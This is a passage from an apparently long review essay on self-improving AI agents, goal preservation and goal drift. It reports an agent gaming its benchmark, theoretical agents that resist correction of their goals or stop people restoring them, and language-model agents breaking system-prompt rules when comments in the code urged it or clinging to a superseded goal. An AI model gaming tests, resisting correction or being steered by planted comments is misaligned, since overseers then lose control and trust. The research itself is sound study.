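The skill that carried over seems to have been record-keeping. The hyperagents wrote tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory for lessons learned. In one run, generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but accepted only a quarter of them, while generation 64 judged 61% correctly and accepted about half. In its notes, the hyperagent praised generation 64's balance and proposed combining it with generation 55's stricter reasoning. After generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the hyperagent set a new target of 62–64% accuracy with 55–65% of papers rejected. The official score did not include balance. The hyperagent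 adopted it as a subgoal to raise accuracy, and other things being equal, the selection rule would still have favored a lopsided agent with a higher score.

In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was initially random choice. This went one step beyond adding subgoals because the rule is itself a criterion. In every run, the hyperagents replaced random choice within a few rounds with variants of a classic formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. Later versions had bonuses for diversity, and some runs explored more when progress stalled.

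The average score on the two jobs rose from 0.030 to 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. With five runs per method, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant. The hyperagents could reinvent known selection methods, but they did not find one that beat the handwritten rule.

### Reframing the problem under the same benchmark

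If search stalls because the agent keeps refining one approach, a new way of looking at the problem might restart it. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a system to test this idea on DNA motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. One agent, the Scientist, writes down a hypothesis and a predicted score, changes its algorithm, runs the benchmark and compares the result with the prediction. After a set number of rounds without improvement, a second agent takes a turn. It is called the Kuhn agent after Thomas Kuhn, who described scientific revolutions as changes in how scientists see a problem. The Kuhn agent gets the Scientist's instructions but not the record of past experiments. It also gets a randomly generated prompt that pairs an assumption in the field with an idea from another discipline, such as the analysis of load-bearing structures in architecture. The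 benchmark scores both agents' algorithms in the same way.

The system produced a new algorithm, DALE, which scored 0.842 on average over 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool STREME. The score is the probability that a real binding sequence ranks above a decoy, so random ranking would score 0.5. DALE also ran eleven times faster.

Smith then tested whether the elaborate process was responsible for the results. He ran ten versions of the system, most of them with some part removed or changed, ten times each on a smaller benchmark. For comparison, he estimated that the best of 15 independent answers by the same language model, with no loop, would score about 0.846. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat their comparison. The full framework averaged 0.803 at its best and used about 111 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run, compared with about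 15 million for 15 fresh answers. The strongest version averaged 0.891, and its prompt contained only the problem statement, the evaluation interface, a baseline and the last attempt.

This lead disappeared on a held-out benchmark of 53 proteins, where the best algorithm from the minimal version scored 0.874, the best from the full framework 0.877, and the best single answer produced without a loop 0.876. Smith concludes that the agents were sampling and recombining what the model had already learned in training, rather than reaching new knowledge by reasoning.

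Smith has less evidence about reframing itself. He describes the Kuhn agent as not essential, but none of his ten versions removes only that agent. A more direct test added only a new framing of the problem to an evolutionary search program. One of its three runs produced the best held-out score in the study, 0.882, but the other two scored 0.805 and 0.702. Three runs are too few to separate the effect of a good framing from luck.

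The fixed benchmark also became a less reliable guide as the search optimized against it. In one run the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score on the smaller benchmark kept climbing. This could happen even without repeated revision. When Smith picked the top scorer from pools of independent answers, the held-out results in one set of pools got worse as the pools grew. A reframing agent cannot fix this, because its ideas are scored on the same benchmark. Early in the project, a benchmark of synthetic data had stalled the search, with 49 consecutive runs that yielded no improvement. Progress resumed after Smith replaced the data with real sequences. He made several other changes at the same time, including adding the Kuhn agent, so the new benchmark may not fully explain the recovery, but only a person could have replaced the old one.

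Smith's findings do not contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, but they suggest that some of the apparent benefit of self-improvement could come from extra sampling. The Hyperagents experiments did not include a comparison with many fresh, independent answers from the same model. They also counted rounds rather than computation, even though an evolved agent may call its language model more often in each round. Smith tested only one problem, motif finding, with one model, GLM-4.7, which could have learned from the many motif-finding methods in earlier research. The equation-finding experiments in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* support the same conclusion, but neither study let agents rewrite their own method of improvement.

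### Stated limits

Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Their experiments used finite sets of tasks, fixed evaluation and language models whose weights never changed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be responsible, and propose generating new tasks as the agents improve and letting the evaluators change as well. Because the language models were also fixed, it is unclear which limit stopped progress first, or whether a system could keep producing novelty indefinitely by adding subgoals under fixed criteria.

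*Darwin Gödel Machine* lists similar constraints. A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, the language model limits what the agents can do, and the design assumes that agents that score better on programming tests are also better at improving themselves. An agent can also raise its score by gaming the test, as one did in a side experiment. The paper likewise proposes letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that a single objective no longer limits improvement. Even without gaming, a finite benchmark would eventually stop guiding the search, because once an agent solved every Polyglot exercise, the score could not rank any later agent above it.

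## Would a rational system rewrite its top-level objective?

A system that has exhausted its benchmark could find new things to aim at by replacing the objective behind the benchmark. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the influential argument that a rational system would refuse to do this. He counted preserving its goals among the basic drives of any sufficiently intelligent system. Bostrom made a similar case in *The Superintelligent Will*.

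### The case for keeping a goal

Suppose a program's only goal is to prove theorems, and it is considering changing that goal to painting. Editing the goal is an action like any other, so the program judges it by how many theorems will follow. With painting as its goal, it would prove few theorems or none, so it leaves its goal alone. Painting might be easier, and the program might fully achieve its new goal, but neither counts toward the current one.

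The argument doesn't require the program to have any special attachment to its goal. The program protects its goal just as it would protect its power supply, because the theorems depend on it. The argument therefore covers a very wide range of final goals, but not subgoals.

Keeping the goal is only a means of achieving it, so the argument has exceptions where a change would serve the present goal better. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for these. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate. Other agents may respond to what it wants, so it might acquire a genuine desire for revenge if that would deter rivals from attacking. Storing and applying a goal also takes memory and computation, so an agent short of both might delete a clause about a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

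Suppose engineers plan to shut the theorem prover down after two more theorems, but would let it keep running if it made bridge design its top-level objective. As a bridge designer, it would prove six theorems along the way. Six theorems are better than two by its present goal, so it should adopt the new objective.

### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and three colleagues turned the argument into theorems. At each step in their model, the agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will use next. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues measure the agent's performance by its original utility function $u_1$, even if it has since switched to another.

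There are two mistakes that such an agent can make when it works out the value of an action. It can judge a future step by the goal it will have by then, and not by the goal it has now. It can also overlook the fact that changing itself will change what it does later. The three agents in the paper differ in which of these mistakes they make. At time $t$ they maximize, respectively,

$$
\begin{aligned}
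\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The forecast $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ assumes that the agent's current policy will keep choosing its actions, while $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ follows whatever policy the agent will have after its changes. The subscript on $u$ shows whether the utility function is today's ($u_t$) or the one in force at the time ($u_{k+1}$).

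Suppose the theorem prover has twenty days left and proves a theorem every second day. Its goal gives 1 for each day it proves a theorem and 0 for each day it doesn't. It may keep this goal, or switch to one that gives 1 every day whatever happens, after which it would prove nothing. We ignore discounting.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
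| Hedonistic | 10 | 20 | Switches | 0 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent | 10 or 0 |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps the goal | 10 |

The hedonistic agent scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, and the new goal gives full marks on twenty days. The ignorant agent uses its present goal throughout, but it does not predict that the edit will affect its behaviour. It expects to go on proving theorems either way, so it is indifferent to the switch. The realistic agent also uses its present goal, and it foresees that after the switch it would stop working. Discounting changes little. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and no end date, a goal satisfied at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$, and a theorem at every second step is worth about 10.3.

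Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For the hedonistic agent, no policy has a higher value than the one that always installs a utility function that always equals 1. For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in one self-modification have the same value, so the agent may wreck itself by accident. For the realistic agent, if its first policy is optimal by $u_1$, every later policy it installs chooses actions as good by $u_1$ as those the first policy would have chosen.

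To prove this last result, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. In the model every observation has some chance of occurring, so the new policy lowers the expected $u_1$-utility. An optimal agent would therefore keep its original policy, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is true even for ignorant agents. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. It still allows some self-modification, such as rewriting code to run faster. It covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a new policy might behave badly in situations that never come up.

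In the paper's example, a chess program that plays through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic version uses the bug and then has nothing left to do except stop people from restoring the old goal. A realistic version leaves the bug alone, because its future self would play worse chess if it used the bug. It might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function, not to the evidence fed into it. Everitt and colleagues also warn that agents built to maximize the utility of each moment as it comes, as in reinforcement learning, have the same incentive as the hedonistic version.

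The theorem's model rules out the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allow. Its utility functions score moves and observations but not the agent's own modifications, so the agent cannot have preferences about its own goals. Its environment does not react to the agent's modifications, so no rival or engineer can respond to a change of goal. This assumption fails for the would-be bridge designer. The model also assumes that agents can compute optimal policies without using time or resources.

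Even where the theorem applies, stability has drawbacks. Some designs let the utility function change as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent would then have reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because its later versions would otherwise maximize a different function. If its designers make it try uncertain actions to learn about the world, it may remove that habit too, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. It will also resist designers who try to correct a mistaken goal.

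### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine evaluates changes much as the realistic agent does, using its present goal and including later consequences, but it may make a change only after proving that the change is justified. It starts with two programs running in parallel. One is a problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, that interacts with the outside world. The other, the proof searcher, searches for proofs that justify rewriting the software. The machine also stores axioms describing its hardware, the costs of its actions, what its designers know about the environment, its initial code and its utility function $u$. Because the axioms cover the proof searcher itself, the machine can prove theorems about its own future behaviour.

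The proof searcher tests short programs that write proofs, giving each one time in proportion to its prior probability. In phase $i$, it runs every program $w$ whose prior probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$ for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps, so a program that never halts cannot block the others. A program with probability 1/8 gets its first step in phase 3 and up to 128 steps in phase 10, when a program with probability 1/1024 gets its first.

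Such a program can also draft replacement code for the machine. The machine runs the replacement only if the proof ends in the target theorem, which in simplified notation is

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1).$$

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it kept searching, including adopting any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber derives his optimality theorem from this. If the axioms are consistent, the first rewrite that passes the test has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

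Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not adopt a bogus utility function under which it would soon receive huge rewards, because it uses the old $u$ to evaluate any replacement for $u$. In the theorem prover's case, switching has a value of 0 under the old goal and staying put has a value of 10, so the target theorem is false and a sound proof searcher will never prove it. The machine might, however, prove that a new formula is an improvement if it ranks every outcome as the old one does but takes less time to compute, since $u$ accounts for computation time.

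The machine also avoids the gradual drift of a chain of unanchored judges, because the proof for the first rewrite must include the effects of all the later rewrites it leads to, measured by the utility function in force when the proof is made.

The guarantee covers only improvements that the machine can prove. It has to ignore any others, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it would never prove a target theorem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can determine for every possible change whether it is an improvement. They also observe that practical systems have replaced such proofs with statistical tests and benchmarks.

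A machine that keeps $u$ may still stop looking for anything new. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Why assume a fixed goal?

Both formal models start with an agent that already has one goal governing everything it does. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect advanced AI to be built this way. The post calls this structure a wrapper. The system has many abilities, such as playing chess, constructing proofs or reading people's feelings, and each pursues its own subgoals. An outer loop with a single terminal goal decides when to use each ability, and nothing inside the loop can change that goal.

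The wrapper doesn't contribute to a system's abilities, since wanting to maximize paperclips doesn't teach it to play chess. Humans surpassed other apes in ability without one. Their goals change over their lives, and they often welcome this, whereas an agent with a wrapper would try to prevent it. Skilled planning doesn't require a wrapper either. A person can win a chess tournament, rent a car with the prize money and drive to buy milk, reasoning from means to ends at every stage, without one fixed goal steering all their plans. Nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with a wrapper would protect its goal, but argues that this doesn't explain how the agent came to have a wrapper.

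Defenders of the original argument can answer that an agent with unstable goals tends to make them stable. Suppose an agent cares about theorems on weekdays and paintings at weekends. On Friday it has a reason to delete its weekend goal so that its current goal lasts, and on Sunday it has the same reason to delete its weekday goal. The goals stop changing if either edit succeeds, or if the agent settles on a fixed mixture to avoid undoing its own work.

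This answer works only if the agent on Friday judges the following weekend by Friday's goal, which already makes it something like a realistic agent. People only sometimes judge their future by their current goals. For example, someone who expects to care less about their career after having children doesn't usually take steps to prevent this. A review posted under the essay adds that what neural networks learn has always depended heavily on their training data, so the reviewer expects any pull toward a fixed outer goal to be tiny compared with the pull toward goals that people specify.

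In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds that instrumental rationality still biases them toward preserving those desires. This strengthens the original argument, which therefore doesn't need to assume anything about what an agent wants. But Gallow's agents have desires and choose by decision theory from the outset, so his result does not answer nostalgebraist's question about where such agents would come from.

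The answer matters because nostalgebraist thinks that agents with a wrapper are inevitably hard to align. An agent without one might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion. The formal results describe what follows if a system has a wrapper, but they don't estimate how likely a system is to have one.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which concerns the choice of ends. The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality. They argue that giving up a goal does not mean failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

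In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. She never fails to act on the goal while she has it, because no one presents her with cake on Monday.

One account of instrumental rationality gives some support to the idea that a rational system could rewrite its top-level objective. On the "wide-scope" reading, it is irrational to have an end, believe that some means is necessary to it, and not intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out of this combination: intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief. Dropping the end therefore satisfies the requirement. The entry also reports an objection to treating all three alike, since giving up a belief just to escape the conflict seems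 less rational than the other two.

In an online discussion of the paper, Southan emphasizes that its conclusion is narrow. The paper does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and it allows for other reasons to keep a goal, such as an agent's own well-being. A person who gives up a goal may end up worse off, which would be a different kind of mistake, but a superintelligence might have no well-being to lose.

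One critic in the discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. On Southan and colleagues' account, she is not irrational to ignore the button. The critic argues that she makes a mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to a blue wall. Southan answers that an agent can look ahead with its current goal and still count the later failure as irrelevant, because by then the goal will no longer be its own.

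The dispute is about what having a goal involves. Another critic distinguishes an agent that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)]$, where $V_{t_0}$ is its initial value function and $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, from one that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t V_t(s_t)]$, where $V_t$ is its value function at time $t$. The first corresponds to the realistic agent and the second to the hedonistic one, which would quickly adopt an easy goal. Southan means neither, since the paper's agent neither gains nor loses anything by abandoning its goal.

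We can define such an agent by counting lapses, meaning occasions on which it has a goal and fails to serve it. The theorem prover has no lapses if it keeps its goal and does its best, and it also has none if it drops the goal. An agent that aims only to avoid lapses is therefore indifferent between keeping the goal and dropping it, much like the ignorant agent, although it foresees the consequences perfectly well. An agent that wants theorems to exist will prefer ten to none. So the objection refutes the claim that rationality alone makes every agent guard its goals, but it does not affect the theorem about realistic agents, because a utility function of the kind Everitt and colleagues use assigns value to a theorem proved on day 12 whatever the agent wants that day.

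Critics then argue that future AI systems will probably have the first kind of preference, because humans roughly do and current systems seem to. Southan finds this plausible but points out that it makes the argument depend on what particular systems are like, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about any likely superintelligence, including a very alien one.

### Reasoning about final ends

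Southan and colleagues set ends-rationality aside because it would obviously allow an agent to change its goals. Some philosophers think people do reason about their final ends and can do so rationally. David Schmidtz, in "Choosing Ends" (1994), describes ends that a person achieves by acquiring other ends. Someone may want to find a career worth devoting themselves to, and satisfy that wish by coming to care about medicine for its own sake. They chose the new final end for a reason, though they do not pursue it as a means to anything else. Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), argues that people can deliberate about their ends by making vague ones more specific and revising them so that they fit together.

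A defender of goal preservation can accept Schmidtz's case. The person already wanted a worthwhile career, and they chose medicine by that higher standard. A Gödel machine with the same goal could in principle make the same choice. But once the person has found a career, the original wish may be satisfied and stop guiding their choices. If they later had to choose between medicine and a new calling, they might judge the choice entirely by their commitment to medicine. Their top-level objective would then have changed through a series of reasonable steps.

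Richardson's view is harder to accommodate, because it does not require a single highest end that stays fixed while the others change. The defender can treat making an end more specific as filling in a goal, not replacing it. The defender can also describe weighing ends against one another as applying an underlying utility function, but this is open to doubt. If a person's priorities take shape only as they deliberate, there may be no prior function by which to judge the result. The theorems neither support nor refute this picture of deliberation, since they assume a complete utility function, which leaves nothing to specify.

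### What the results assume

The realistic agent's stability depends on having, from the start, an explicit utility function that scores every possible history. Many systems have only a sentence of instructions or whatever goals training left in their weights, and experiments are needed to find out how language-model agents treat goals they can edit. Everitt and colleagues also assume that only the agent can change its goal, so cases where outsiders can edit the agent need separate analysis.

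The other main assumption is correct foresight. In the model, an agent that chooses a new policy or utility function gets exactly that one and knows what the change will do. Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step. An agent that had to learn the effects of its own changes by trial could still lose its goal, even if it were realistic in its intentions.

A rational system could even lose its goal through choices that are rational by that goal. Suppose the theorem prover can rewrite its code to work twice as fast, with a 90% chance that its goal survives the rewrite and a 10% chance that it afterwards proves nothing. Keeping the old code yields 10 theorems and the rewrite yields an expected 18, so by its present goal it should take the risk. If it accepts five such rewrites in a row, the chance that the original goal survives is about 59%. The Gödel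 machine would also accept these rewrites if it could prove the odds, because its utility function is an expected value and the target theorem compares only expected values.

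## What do language-model agents do when they may rewrite their own values and goals?

Researchers can study how a language-model agent treats its goals by letting it edit its system prompt, the instructions it reads before starting work, and recording what it writes. They can also leave the instructions unchanged and check whether the agent keeps to them.

### Rewriting an empty prompt

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, which were initially empty. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, and tested the draft in conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft as its system prompt. It then saved the draft as the next version, discarded it, or ended the run by declaring that no further change was worthwhile. The default limit was 20 versions.

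Each run used one of three instructions. One assigned no goal and let the model use the tools as it liked. Another asked for a happier version of the model, and the last asked for a better version, as defined by the model. All three allowed the model to stop. Stroganov ran every combination of model and instruction three times, for a total of 54 runs.

These instructions leave the top-level objective open to different degrees. "Be better" is a fixed standard for judging the prompt, but it is so broad that almost any prompt could meet it. Under the no-goal instruction, there is no written standard for comparing prompts, so the only remaining standard is in the model's weights, which no run could change.

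| Runs that the model ended itself | No goal | Be happier | Be better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

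Stroganov concludes that whether an agent stops depends more on the model than on the instruction. This is clearly true at the extremes, where both Claude models stopped in every run, after about three versions on average, and GPT-4o stopped in 11% of runs. But the instruction mattered a great deal for GPT-5.1 and Grok-4. Grok-4's failures to stop are also less certain than they look, because its three "be better" runs hit a technical limit at version 18 or 19.

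The models that always stopped also discarded the largest shares of their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of the 88 drafts it wrote, while GPT-4o discarded under 4% of 252. The two behaviors are only loosely related, since Gemini-3 Pro discarded 44% but stopped in only two runs.

Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's "be better" runs to 101 versions to see whether it would eventually stop, and it did not. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of its distinct words were new each time. Version 50 kept the eight sections of version 49 but changed their labels, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". GPT-4o described this edit as a significant improvement in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. Similarly, Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and described the change as a genuine step forward.

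In most runs of every model, the prompts included honesty, clarity and curiosity from the first version. In 22 of the 54 runs, however, a later version dropped all the vocabulary that an earlier version had used for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty). Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts that models wrote under the no-goal instruction for words about domination, deception and power-seeking, and found none.

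The instruction to be happier changed what the prompts were about. Nearly every "be better" prompt named a user to serve, but on average only 31% of the "be happier" prompts did. In one Claude Sonnet run, the prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini-3 Pro adopted a series of personas, criticizing the previous one each time. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener because a tapestry does not grow, and later dropped the Gardener before returning to it.

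The shared values probably came from training. Stroganov asked five of the models directly what they cared about, with no system prompt and no rewriting, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than those of the other models. The margins were small, especially for Grok-4. The recurrence of honesty is weak evidence that models preserve their values when they could change them, because the prompt started empty, with no written goal to preserve, and nothing pushed the models toward dishonesty.

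### The blind audit

Stroganov also tested whether the saved changes in the "be better" runs were improvements. For each change in a sample, he took a question that the model had used to test its new prompt and generated two answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. A judge picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, then compared the two again in reverse order. A verdict counted only if it was the same in both orders. The judge was the same model, running on the old prompt, and a second judge with no prompt gave similar results. The audit left out Gemini-3 Pro, which its provider had withdrawn.

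| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1's changes to its prompt made its answers worse more often than better, by its own judgement. Its prompts grew long, and the judge tended to prefer the shorter, more concrete answers that the old prompts produced. The Claude models' good result comes mostly from the first step, when they went from having no prompt to having one. Only six comparisons cover the two models' later changes, and of these, two were better, two worse and two undecided.

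In the GPT-4o row, GPT-4o reversed all 20 of its verdicts when the answers swapped order, which means that it was choosing by position. A judge choosing at random would have reversed only about half the time. GPT-4o could have chosen by position because the two answers were equally good or because it was too biased toward one position to notice a difference. Telling these apart would require a judge from another model family.

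None of the models allowed for chance in their own tests. Stroganov searched 631 notes and declarations from the "be better" runs and found no case where a model treated a difference between two drafts as possible noise or repeated a test to check.

Except for this audit, the study measures the text of the prompts, not how the models behave. A prompt can keep the word "honesty" through a hundred versions without affecting whether the model is honest. Each condition had three runs, so one different outcome changes a rate by 33 percentage points. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped write the paper, although scripts computed the counts from logs he has released.

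### Values that guide a coding agent

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tests whether written values change an agent's behaviour. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, improves a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Its only memory between sessions is the files it saves. At the start of each session it reads an instruction file that contains a short statement of values, a set of safety rules and a pointer to the task. It must then make the one change that most advances its values.

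The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who contrasts openness to change with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence. Liang and colleagues compared each statement with a one-sentence control telling the agent that it had no inherent values. A placebo of similar length described the pleasures of rain and birdsong. They ran every version ten times on each of six tasks, which included packing circles into a square, playing the tile game 2048, and solving a contest problem in which a program draws a net around mackerel while leaving out sardines.

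They report effects as Cliff's delta. Take a random run $x$ with the values and a random control run $y$. Then

$$\delta = P(x > y) - P(x < y).$$

Comparing ten runs with ten others gives 100 pairs. If the runs with values win 80 and lose 20, delta is +0.60, the result for openness on the fishing problem. A delta of 0 means neither side tends to win. Liang and colleagues put the scores for each task on a common scale before pooling the tasks.

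| Values | Main idea of the statement | Pooled delta | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Prefer bold rewrites and keep several approaches alive | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Conservation | Take the smallest verified step and stop when the problem is solved | −0.27 | 0.003 |
| Self-enhancement | Beat the standing record | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Self-transcendence | Serve everyone the work reaches | −0.16 | 0.043 |
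| Placebo | Enjoy light, weather and birdsong | −0.06 | 0.355 |

A delta of +0.38 means that, ignoring ties, the openness run wins about 69% of pairs. The conservation run wins about 36%. When each task is analyzed separately, openness showed a significant gain over the control only on the fishing problem and circle packing, and it did slightly worse than the control on 2048.

The values also changed what the agents built. On the fishing problem, every openness agent ended with a program that searched over freely shaped regions or used graph cuts (a method for dividing a network), while every conservation agent kept a simpler search by columns. Values had less effect when agents had fewer choices to make. In a version of 2048 where the game-playing engine was fixed and the agent could only tune its settings, the spread of average scores across the six conditions fell from 1.81 standard deviations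 to 0.70.

In a follow-up on the fishing problem, the agents could edit their value statements and carry the edits into later sessions. The average score for openness fell from 571,927 to 557,242, and the score for conservation rose from 511,544 to 536,851. Both changes were statistically significant. The gap between the best and worst of the six averages shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Agents that started without values scored about the same whether or not they could add some. The value statements tended to grow to several times their original length, and most became specific to the task.

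Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to design the values. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, on one task with one model, agents made a good statement of values worse and a bad one better. The agents may have edited the statements toward the model's default behavior, or the statements may have turned into notes about the fishing problem, leaving less of the original values to affect the results. Either explanation would fit the scores.

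Even in the follow-up, the agent could not freely rewrite its top-level objective. It could rewrite its value statement, which is a criterion because the agent uses it to rank the changes it might make next. The scoring program above that statement stayed fixed, as did the safety rules, which prohibited the agent from weakening its tests or leaving its workspace. In the main experiments, the system also restored the original values before every session, so no edits carried over.

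### Drift inherited from another agent

In stock-trading experiments by Menon and colleagues, the agents had no tool for editing their goal of maximizing profit, yet several newer models that took over from GPT-4o-mini inherited its drift toward low-emission companies. The researchers ran each condition ten times and observed the new model for ten steps after it took over. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned all the money to profitable stocks.

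A longer history made it harder for models to return to the profit goal. In the runs with a temporary emissions goal, GPT-4o-mini worked through that phase and ten more steps before the new model took over. When the temporary phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini-2.5-Flash consistently returned to the profit goal within ten steps, but when it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did.

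One possible cause of the drift is unclear instructions. When Menon and colleagues explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including shares it already held, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting, but most of the other models improved only a little. Another possible cause is that agents give too little weight to the system prompt. To test this, the researchers gave agents a user message that contradicted the system prompt and counted how often they followed each. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, yet it was among the models that inherited drift most readily, so obedience in a direct conflict did not reliably show which models would resist drift.

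The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent was told to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to go by medical need. Drift was the share of patient pairs ranked contrary to this instruction. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. An agent that put the sickest patients first would therefore score as having drifted, though many people would prefer its choice.

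An agent can also fail by keeping a goal that it should give up. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to ask for minimal emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that kept the old goal had missed the change or ignored it. Those models' earlier actions, still in the conversation, seem to have influenced them more than the new instruction.

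### Uneven drift in coding agents

The same six researchers studied coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson et al., 2026). The system prompt contained a rule that favoured one value over another, such as keeping customer records complete at the expense of privacy. The agent carried out 12 programming tasks in random order. The researchers tested each rule with and without comments in the code urging the agent to break it. These comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical violation. The researchers used three pairs of values, with the rule favouring each value in turn, and ran each condition ten times for each of three models.

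GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke a rule against anonymizing records when the comments argued for privacy, but almost never broke the opposite rule when the comments argued for complete data. GPT-5 mini always followed the first rule without the comments and broke it almost every time with them. When the rule favoured speed over security checks, its violation rate rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth task. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise, but the agent had read more comments by then.

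Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, exported records without anonymizing them when comments argued for complete data. This went against its instructions, and it told the user it had done so. Grok-4, a different model from the same company, had named safety among its values in more of Stroganov's runs than any other model. The comparison is only suggestive, but it shows why a model's stated values are a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

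Saebo and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that trained values such as security and privacy can outweigh written instructions, and that someone able to add comments to the code could exploit this. The rules were somewhat artificial because every task had to present a clear either-or choice. All three pairs involved values close to safety, so drift might look different for a pair such as readability and speed. A second check suggested that the violations that occurred without pressure were mistakes.

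### Deliberate changes and drift

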